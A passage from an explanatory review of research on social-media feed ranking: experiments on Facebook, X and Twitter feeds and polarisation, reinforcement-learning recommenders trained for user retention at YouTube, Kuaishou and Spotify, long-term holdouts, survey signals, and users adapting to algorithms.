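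A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures affected the result. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained 59. If the measures cut that number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. But the drop began on 3 November and affected only about 50 of the experiment's 91 days, which lowers the estimate to about 68. On either assumption, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown roughly 22% to 32% less untrustworthy material than the chronological feed. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in election rumours could have hidden some of the measures' effect.

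Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". Bagchi and colleagues point out a further problem, which is that the comparison feed changed partway through the study. This matters most for the findings on exposure. By the calculation above, the emergency measures widened the difference in misinformation between the ranked and chronological feeds, so they do not obviously explain why the study found no effect on attitudes. They could still have contributed, because the chronological feed was also less uncivil, and the effects of the two differences might have cancelled out. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources were probably less vulnerable, since both groups in each still had a ranked feed.

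Bagchi and colleagues also raise a problem that affects any study of a live platform. Unlike academics, who register their study plans in advance, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 measures started or exactly what they did. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed only while the study ran.

### Do users shape the feed?

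Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, gave the company's view in a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. He argued that users shape their feeds as much as their feeds shape them, because they choose their friends, pages and groups and decide what to click on.

The 2020 experiments give this some support. When treated users in the echo-chamber experiment saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the comparison group to engage with it, and their rate of commenting on and resharing such posts rose by 0.13 SD. They saw more posts from the other side but were less likely to respond to each one, so their tastes evidently persisted despite the change in their feeds.

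But these tastes did not restore the old feed. The like-minded share stayed near 36% for three months, apart from two days when a technical fault raised it, and users' total engagement with like-minded sources fell. Facebook could cut the like-minded content people saw by a third and keep it at that level, whatever they clicked on. So Clegg's "as much as" overstates users' influence over what they see, although the results on attitudes fit the company's argument well.

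It is also hard to credit users for their choices because most participants had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment, and that feed may have influenced which pages they followed and which groups they joined. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of this earlier use.

### What people click on and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without having to change how they used Twitter.

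The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other party and slightly better about their own. They also felt happier, angrier and sadder, so the ranking seems to have favored tweets that stirred strong feelings in general, though political tweets mostly made people angry.

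In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built another list for each person from the same tweets, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and people's feelings about the other party were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking. Many people seem not to mind hostility aimed at someone else. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they cut hostility considerably without showing people more tweets from their own side.

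The study is a weak test of what a platform could do with all its posts, because the list was chosen from about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. The study also recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and those feelings may fade within minutes. But it is good evidence that the ranking changed what people saw in ways they had not asked for.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

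Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered real feeds on X, without the company's cooperation, to find out whether hostile posts affect people for longer. *Science* published their 2024 paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted each user's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy. These included dislike of the other party, support for political violence, and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as polarising if it showed at least four of these signs, as about one in ten did before the intervention.

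The main experiment included 727 people. The extension moved polarising posts far down the treated group's feeds, so that group saw 91% fewer of these posts than the comparison group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added polarising posts from the user's own side of politics to the feed, raising exposure by 23%. In July and August 2024, the researchers recorded people's normal use for three days and then altered the feeds for seven.

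People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees of cooling. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that adding and removing hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, especially as the two changes in exposure were so different in size. About three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

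When asked in short questions inserted into the feed, people also reported feeling about five points less angry, out of 100, when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points angrier when they saw more. In the survey the day after the experiment ended, anger did not differ significantly between the groups, but the change in feelings about the other party remained.

Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down the feed had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and suggest that a platform could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement. When they moved these posts down, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. In a sample this small, these differences could easily be chance. But if they were real, the platform's owner would notice the loss of about a sixth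 of its likes and more than a third of its reposts.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a setting that let users choose between X's ranked "For you" feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and of switching it off in the second.

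Switching on the algorithmic feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. It also made political views more conservative by 0.12 SD, on an index of opinions about policies and current events. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, unfavourably. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

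Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If doing so had fully reversed the shift in opinion, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.017 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.045, so a full reversal is very unlikely. This may explain why the chronological feed did not change attitudes in the 2020 study. Taking the algorithm away from people who have used it for years does not show how they would think if they had never used it.

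Gauthier and colleagues think the difference is partly due to whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained a larger share of posts from political activists and less than half the share from news organisations. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly activists. If they had looked at their chronological feeds after seven weeks, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not unfollow such accounts, so they kept seeing posts from them.

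This is a convincing account of how a ranked feed's effects can outlast it. It also weakens Clegg's argument, because some of the choices users make to shape their feeds result from earlier ranking. But it may not explain the whole difference. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the researchers had to combine evidence from two groups of people. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may differ in ways that no survey measured, such as how strongly they react to one.

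The experiment also can't show whether X intended the conservative tilt, because the researchers tested whatever ranking the company was using at the time and did not vary its weights. An earlier study, which they cite, found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. The tilt might therefore be a side effect of ranking for engagement, or it could reflect later decisions by the company.

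### A competition to design a better ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) set out to change people's attitudes in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to propose new rankings, had experts judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two of their own. They used a browser extension to alter the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample of 9,386 people was the largest of the experiments that researchers ran without a platform's help.

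Each volunteer kept the normal feeds or received one of five alternatives. Two used software from Google's Jigsaw unit to move up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fourth showed people posts that broke political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

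Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people rated their own side less warmly. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Only two of the individual rankings had a statistically significant effect on polarisation: the one that moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down (0.042 SD), and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The extra news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. The new rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

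The altered feeds had small effects on how long people used each platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues infer that at least some platforms could change their ranking to benefit society without losing engagement. This is a fair inference about time spent on desktop computers, which is all they could measure. X might care more about advertising income or time spent on phones, and the experiment could not show how either would change.

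Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or posts that broke stereotypes, possibly because some people open these apps to relax. The news ranking was also one of the two that reduced polarisation most, so an owner using it would have had to choose between a less divided population and happier users.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so dropouts probably did not create the effect. But those who remained may not be typical of the platforms' users, most of whom use them mainly on phones.

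### How large are the effects?

Only some of the experiments report affective polarisation in standard deviations. Piccardi and colleagues reported it in degrees, so converting their result requires an assumption. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 degrees, a change of 2.11 degrees is about 0.1 SD.

| Experiment | Time under the new feed | Change in affective polarisation |
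|---|---|---|
| Three Facebook experiments, 2020 | 3 months | Under 0.03 SD, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 1 week | About 0.1 SD lower |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 7 weeks | 0.004 SD lower, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues, all new rankings | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | 0.027 SD lower |

The comparison is imperfect because Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, Gauthier and colleagues combined polarisation with party loyalty, and Stray and colleagues combined the thermometer with questions about friendship. Still, the disagreement between the studies looks smaller in the table than in their titles. The improvement in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is about as large as the estimates that led Nyhan and colleagues to report no measurable effect. They calculated that they could have detected a change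 of 0.019 SD in affective polarisation within their sample, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as the challenge's, which is only slightly above that threshold.

Researchers who found effects converted them into years to make them easier to picture. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so an effect of 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of that rise. This conversion can mislead because it compares a difference between two groups over a few months with a long-term trend that has many causes. It also doesn't mean that new rankings would keep removing two and a half years' worth of polarisation.

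Which posts are targeted seems to matter more than how many. Reducing like-minded posts by a third did not change attitudes, while Piccardi and colleagues found an effect when they targeted about a tenth of the feed. A platform owner would probably reduce hostility more by downranking hostile posts than by varying the politics of people's sources. The evidence is limited, because the experiments also differed in platform, year and length.

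### When everyone's feed changes

Like A/B tests, all of these experiments can miss part of what would happen if an owner changed the feed for everybody.

Let *Y*(*d*, *p*) be the average outcome for users with feed *d* (1 for new, 0 for old) when a share *p* of the whole platform has the new feed. The effect of changing everyone's feed has two parts:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \left[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\right] + \left[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\right]$$

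A small experiment measures the left bracket, which is the effect on someone whose feed changes while everyone else's stays the same. It misses almost all of the right bracket, which is the additional effect of everyone else's feed changing too.

These experiments are small relative to the platforms. The 2020 experiment on like-minded sources, for example, changed the feeds of about 11,700 people, or roughly one in 20,000 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month. If a participant had 300 friends spread at random across the platform, the chance that any of them also had the new feed was about 1.5%. The friends kept posting what they would have posted anyway, as did newspapers and politicians.

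How much this matters depends on how strongly people affect each other. Suppose that a new feed reduces a user's hostility by δ directly, and that when everyone else's hostility falls by one unit, the user's own falls by a further *b* units. If everyone gets the new feed and hostility falls by *x*, then

$$x = \delta + bx, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{\delta}{1-b}$$

If δ is the 0.027 SD from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the total effect would be 0.039 SD with a *b* of 0.3 and 0.135 SD with a *b* of 0.8. None of these experiments measured *b*. *b* could also be negative, if people reacted to a calmer feed by being more provocative to stand out. With a *b* of −0.5, the total effect would shrink to 0.018 SD.

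Stray and colleagues expect the indirect effects to help. They cite experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising posts, and argue that journalists and politicians would write more constructively if a widely used ranking rewarded it. The Polish party that turned negative after 2018 makes it plausible that professionals respond to the ranking, but it is less clear that they would respond sincerely. A politician who learned that the ranking rewarded compassion and reasoning could adopt that tone while still attacking opponents.

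The missing effects could also make a null result misleading. If hostile posts are common partly because people have learned that ranking favors them, a user switched to a chronological feed still sees posts that people wrote for the algorithm. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments, but it also applies to their own study, whose chronological list contained tweets from people who had learned what Twitter rewarded.

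Researchers could detect more of this by randomising whole communities or countries, so that friends and local politicians all experience the new feed together. The estimates would be less precise, because there are far fewer countries than users and countries differ in many other ways. If the experiment divided a country into regions, national newspapers and celebrities would still be writing for audiences in both groups.

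Running an experiment for longer helps with a different problem, which is that users need time to adjust to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that this takes about three months, and argue that the effects they found are therefore likely to last as long as the ranking does. That may be true of users whose feeds change while everyone else's stay the same, but publishers and parties might need longer to find out what a new formula rewards.

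Stray and colleagues also did not test whether the change in attitudes would last after people returned to the old feed. Like Nyhan and colleagues, they surveyed people while the altered feed was still running. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people one day after theirs ended, so none of the three studies established a lasting shift in preferences. The best evidence of persistence comes from X, where people who gave up the ranked feed kept following the accounts they already followed.

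## Recommenders trained to keep people coming back

Facebook's 2018 formula gave most of its points to responses people made soon after seeing a post. A recommender that counts only the next response is myopic. It is rewarded for a misleading thumbnail that gets a click, even if the viewer then closes the app in annoyance and stays away for a week. Several companies have tried to correct this by lengthening the horizon, which is how far into the future the recommender counts reward. YouTube has trained a recommender on reward from the hours after a recommendation, the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou on how soon people return, and Spotify on two months of listening.

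### Learning to plan ahead from old logs

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to music. The state is the user's history, meaning the tracks they have heard and how they responded. The action is the next track, though on other services it may be a whole list. The reward here is 1 point for a like plus up to 0.1 more, depending on how much of the track the user played, so a like is worth as much as ten tracks heard to the end. The recommender then adds the track and the response to the history and chooses again.

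A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the discounted sum of rewards:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward would count. Matveev and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a like ten tracks from now adds about 0.35 points to the sum. They also count reward only within a single session, so their recommender gets no reward if the listener comes back the next day.

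A recommender has to learn mostly from logs of what an earlier policy showed to real people, whereas a chess program can practise against itself millions of times. The logs overrepresent whatever the earlier policy preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that Google engineers used to demonstrate the problem. It has ten items, worth 1 to 10 points according to their number. The old policy shows the worst item most often, 10 times in 55, and the best item only once in 55. A learner that doesn't correct for this imbalance ends up choosing each item in proportion to its total reward in the logs. Items 1 and 10 have the same total, so each gets a probability of 4.5%, while the mediocre items 5 and 6 get 13.6% each.

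The remedy is to multiply each logged example by an importance weight:

$$\omega = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose item *a* in state *s*, and β is the probability that the old policy chose it. If the new policy starts by choosing all ten items equally often, each logged showing of item 10 counts as 5.5 showings and each logged showing of item 1 counts as 0.55. With this weighting, the learner finds the best item.

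For a plan several steps long, an exact correction multiplies the ratios for every step. Ten ratios of 2 make a weight of 1,024, so one lucky session could dominate the training. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) keeps only the ratio for the current step and caps it at about 20. This makes the estimates slightly biased but much steadier. When Google's engineers raised the cap to about 148 on YouTube, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

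### YouTube's move from clicks to hours

YouTube had already lengthened its recommender's horizon a little in 2012, when it switched from clicks to watch time. It said it would favour videos that increased viewing on the next view and on "successive views". It took more viewing as a sign that people were happier, and noted that it also brought in more revenue. The company said viewing time rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that average viewing per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes within the year while the number of views fell. But critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and by 2019 the company was working on a measure of "quality watch time", according to Fortune (2019).

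Chen and colleagues' recommender was one of several programs that selected candidate videos for YouTube's ranking model. Its reward reflected various user activities and was zero for videos the user did not click. The recommender added up these rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so it could learn that a video tends to start an evening of viewing, but not that the video makes people stay away the following week. The short window let the company retrain the model on data less than a day old.

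The engineers tested their improvements one at a time, for several days each. Adding the importance weight did not significantly change viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a page of videos rather than one, raised viewing time by 0.85% and cut the number of videos watched by 0.16%. Chen and colleagues interpreted the extra videos in the first test as a sign of more enjoyment, and the extra viewing time in the second as a sign of a better experience, although the number of videos had fallen. Neither measure is obviously a reliable sign that people enjoyed themselves more or had a better experience.

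Both groups in every test had the same reward and horizon, so the 0.85% gain shows that better learning methods increased viewing. The tests did not measure whether counting 4 to 10 hours works better than counting the next click.

### Kuaishou's reward for a quick return

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that tries to shorten the time between a user's sessions. Its main reward depends on that time, which the company learns only after several hours or days. By then the user may have seen dozens of videos, and nobody can tell which of them brought the person back.

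Cai and colleagues deal with this partly by having a learned policy choose the weights used to rank videos. Each time a Kuaishou user asks for more videos, the policy sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for predicted viewing time, likes, comments and other responses. The ranking software then uses these weights to score the videos. Kuaishou's staff decide what the weights should achieve, whereas Facebook's staff set the weights in their formula themselves.

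People also return or stay away for reasons unrelated to the videos, such as a holiday or a big news story. The system therefore divides the actual time between visits by a rough prediction of it, so someone expected back in 10 hours who returns in 8 counts the same as someone expected back in 40 who returns in 32. Cai and colleagues trained separate policies for heavy and light users, because heavy users return quickly whatever they see and would otherwise dominate the training. They also added an immediate reward for viewing time and interactions, so the system still learns partly from engagement.

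In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, users returned after 2.001 days on average with a basic version that counted only the next return, and after 1.961 days with one that also counted later returns. This is direct evidence that counting later returns brings people back sooner, although the users were simulated. With the full system, the average was 1.892 days.

In the live test, Cai and colleagues compared the full system with a standard method of searching for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.450% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, rose by 0.053%, and seven-day retention rose by 0.063%. Most measures climbed slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20. Cai and colleagues do not explain the late jump, which we would not expect from gradual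 learning alone.

### Two months of podcasts, and Netflix's stand-ins

Spotify's podcast recommender counts the days on which a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, give its formula:

$$score = P(discovery \mid shown) \times E[active\ days \mid discovery]$$

If 10% of people try a show and play it on two days on average, the show scores 0.2. If only 5% try another show but play it on six days on average, that show scores 0.3 and ranks higher. Repeat listening is rare enough for this difference to matter. In Spotify's sample, 8.77 million discoveries led to 26 million days of listening, or about three days each, including the first.

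Because the reward took 60 days to measure, the company couldn't judge new shows and gave them all the same default number of expected days. Zhang and colleagues instead forecast the reward, using a model that learned from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. The model updated its estimate for each new show every day, and its forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations, rewarding a return on the second day worked much worse than using these forecasts.

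The live test lasted two months and covered one shelf of recommendations on Spotify's home page. For recently released shows, days of listening per recommendation seen rose by more than 50%. For all shows they rose by 7%, with slightly fewer discoveries (first listens) but more repeat listening. The comparison group already had the 60-day reward, so the test measured the benefit of learning about that reward sooner. Spotify had found in earlier tests that the reward itself worked better than counting discoveries.

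These percentage gains are much larger than Kuaishou's, but Kuaishou measured use of the whole app rather than a single shelf. If a shelf accounted for 1% of all listening, a gain of 7% there would add at most 0.07% to total listening, and less if people gave up other podcasts to make time for the new ones.

Netflix cares most about whether members keep subscribing, but its engineers consider this impractical as a direct reward. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) instead use a proxy built from actions such as playing a show, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Because finishing a series can take weeks, they predict the missing responses and train on a mixture of real and predicted ones. They say this has worked, but give no figures. They also report that models that do better on past data often produce flat or negative results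 in live tests. They usually attribute this to a mismatch between the proxy and long-term satisfaction, so they revise the proxy and test again.

Google's researchers looked for stand-ins more systematically. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* compares people who visited a platform equally often at first and identifies early behaviour that predicted who would visit more often five months later. The researchers then used that behaviour as a reward. But people with more free time may both behave differently now and visit more later, in which case encouraging the behaviour would achieve nothing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the music service Pandora compared several such statistical methods with a 21-month experiment on advertising, some of them got even the direction of the effect wrong.

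### What a fraction of a percent shows

Kuaishou now has more than 400 million daily users, so a gain of 0.2% would mean about 800,000 more people opening the app each day. A company can detect a gain that small because its tests are so large. One Kuaishou test, reported in *PROMISE* (2026), used groups of about 20 million people. If 80% of users return the next day, chance alone would rarely make two groups of that size differ by more than about 0.025 percentage points.

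Results from 2026 are similar in size. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, while *SWIM* (2026) and *ConAlign* (2026) report tests on Kuaishou itself.

| System | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Next-day and 7-day retention | +0.053%, +0.063% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Users retained after 1 and 7 days | +0.12%, +0.19% |
| *SWIM* | 7-day retention measure | +0.048% (0.01% to 0.09%) |
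| *ConAlign* | Daily users | +0.069% (0.01% to 0.13%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and both nearly reach zero. *ConAlign* calls retention "notoriously difficult to improve" on a mature platform, where most changes to the algorithm have no effect on it or make it worse.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* and *ConAlign* raised retention without using it as the reward. The first added components for viewing time, sharing and new videos, and the second tried to recover users' interests that biased training data had hidden. The comparison is rough because the apps and starting points differ, but it is hard to argue from these figures that training on return visits is especially effective at bringing people back.

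The tests are good evidence that an owner can push a measured behaviour in a chosen direction, but weaker evidence of how far. Fifty successive changes that each added 0.1% would raise the total by about 5% if the effects lasted and did not overlap. Companies publish their successes one at a time, though, and seldom report the combined effect. All these results also measure behaviour on the platform, not lasting preferences.

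### Tests that last a year or more

A large platform runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues talked with experts from 15 platforms about what such short tests miss. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows an exponential curve toward that size, a seven-day test measures only about 15% of the eventual effect.

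The direction usually holds. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. Reversals are more common when a company changes how much quality counts:

- Facebook removed some quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen. After two years they were less active than other users.
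- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook sent people only its more relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, and more after a year.

An owner who judged these changes after two weeks would have kept the clickbait. A formula that rewards only short-term results can therefore fail even by the company's own standard, and rewarding longer-term results can bring the company's interests somewhat closer to its users'.

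Facebook's quality test was a holdout, in which a company keeps a small group on an old or different version while nearly everyone else has the current one. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that summarises two years of each shopper's behaviour, and reports a 5% holdout that ran for ten months after launch. Sales were 1.37% higher for everyone else (confidence interval 0.71% to 2.03%). Like a small A/B test, a holdout misses most of the effect of sellers and creators adapting to the change, because both groups see the results of that adaptation.

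*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent party audit them. These holdouts would reveal the cumulative effect that separate product tests miss, but they would reveal effects on well-being only if platforms also measured well-being.

### Asking people, and guessing their answers

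The obvious way to find out whether people value what they see is to ask them. A platform can show a short survey under a post, such as "Was this worth your time?", and add the answer to its reward formula:

$$score = \dots + w_{survey} \cdot P(yes)$$

The formula needs a predicted probability because few users answer survey questions. Suppose a platform has a billion users who each see 700 posts a week. If it asks each user one question a week and 5% reply, it gets 50 million answers, or one for every 14,000 posts seen. A model has to predict the rest from the post, the user's history and the answers of similar people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, lists the quantity and quality of such data among the main barriers to using it. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who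 don't.

Ranking posts by predicted approval tends to put the model's overestimates at the top. Suppose 100 posts would each get a "yes" from half of their readers, and the model's predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The top post will be the one the model overestimated most, with a predicted approval of about 75%, but only half of its readers will approve of it. If the model makes a consistent mistake, such as mistaking sentimental music for a moving story, the feed will fill up with sentimental music, and creators who notice will supply more of it. Surveying people about the posts that reach the top helps correct the model, but the platform has to keep doing so as the posts change.

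Predictions of survey answers also draw partly on engagement, since that is most of what a platform knows about its users. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about Netflix's predicted thumbs-up. They still prefer it because engineers can more easily discuss how much a thumbs-up should count than what complicated viewing patterns mean.

Academics and Meta employees designed a study to extend this approach. They explained in WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better* that volunteers on Facebook would answer repeated surveys for three months about good experiences, such as spending time online with friends or getting useful advice. The researchers would model how the answers related to the contents of each person's feed. They would then run the experiment again, with Facebook selecting posts that the model predicted would lead to better answers over time.

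The first stage could mislead because someone who is feeling sociable may both see more of their friends' posts and report a better week, without the posts having caused it. The second stage provides a check, because the researchers would find out if feeds chosen by the model failed to improve people's answers.

Meta contributed money, but the outside researchers took no pay, wrote key parts of the code and obtained a contractual guarantee that they could publish. They had not yet run the experiment when they wrote the article. No results appear to have been published as of December 2026, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) does not include the study among its examples of collaborations with platforms. Whether long-term survey answers can steer a Facebook feed remains open.

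### Satisfaction or habit

Companies often treat retention as if it measured satisfaction. Cai and colleagues say that it "reflects user satisfaction", and Cristos Goodrow of YouTube made a similar case for viewing time, telling Businessworld that people's time is precious and that spending more of it on YouTube shows they get more value from it. The best evidence for this view comes from the long tests. People gradually used Facebook less when it stopped filtering out clickbait. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their searches, then came back less often. In both tests, activity rose while the service got worse, and the problem eventually showed up in return visits.

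Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, adds that people given engagement-ranked feeds consistently have much higher long-run retention than those given chronological ones. This suggests that they prefer ranked feeds overall. But retention can miss users' dissatisfaction with part of a feed. The Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues got less value from the political tweets chosen by engagement ranking than from those in a chronological feed.

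Moehring and colleagues worry that maximising engagement leads to problematic overuse. They cite a 2018 note in which Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This is evidence against maximising short-term engagement, and a sufficiently long horizon might correct the problem. A test at Pinterest bears more directly on retention. Adding badges, the small markers that show there is something new to look at, raised the number of daily users by 7%. The effect later shrank to 2.5% but persisted. Some of those people may have been glad of the reminder, but the badges increased visits without improving what people found when they arrived.

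Retention also doesn't measure how recommendations affect anyone other than the user. When Facebook suppressed posts that its survey model rated "bad for the world", people opened the app less often. A recommender trained on return visits would have learned to put those posts back.

Spotify's engineers believe that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form listening habits. That is plausible for a weekly podcast that someone looks forward to, but less so for an app that someone opens forty times a day and wishes they hadn't. Both would count as successes under a reward for returning. A Netflix renewal is somewhat better evidence of value because it costs money, but some people renew only because they forgot to cancel. The longer the period over which the reward is measured, the more a recommender could gain by changing what people want instead of serving what they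 already want.

Retention seems a better guide to users' interests than clicks, mainly because disappointed people eventually leave. The evidence that it tracks those interests closely is much weaker. The live tests at YouTube, Kuaishou and Spotify reported what people did, but not whether they were glad they did it. A year-long holdout could record return visits and answers to a question such as "Would you rather have spent less time here?" If the changes that brought people back most often also increased the share who said yes, the critics would have a strong case.

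## Users and creators who adapt to the formula

A recommender learns from logs of what people did, whether it counts the next click or two months of listening. Many users know that a platform records their clicks, and choose them partly to influence what it recommends next. Engineers usually assume instead that responses depend only on what people saw, so that someone who enjoys a song presses the thumbs-up regardless of how the software will use that response. The people who make the songs and videos also adapt, and they have more at stake than users do.

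### A click as a vote on tomorrow's feed

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people's beliefs about an algorithm change how they behave. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or gave extreme results. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player selected songs at random regardless of what people pressed, so differences between the groups came from what the researchers had told them.

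Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The others heard that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no new information.

People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The uninformed group fell about halfway between. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds and spend roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to train the software faster.

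Participants may simply have been doing what they thought was wanted, since telling people that likes matter is close to asking for more likes. But those told about listening time also used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions did not mention the buttons. This is fairly persuasive evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change what people do. The evidence that participants were planning ahead is weaker. If they were, the information should have had the most effect on those expecting recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. They suggest that participants brought habits from services such as Spotify.

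In their model, a forward-looking user chooses responses to maximise enjoyment over *T* recommendations:

$$\max\; E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

Here *Z* is the recommended item, *B* is the user's response and *U* is the resulting enjoyment. If *T* is 1, the user considers only the current item, as engineers usually assume. If *T* is larger, the best response also depends on how the user expects the algorithm to use it.

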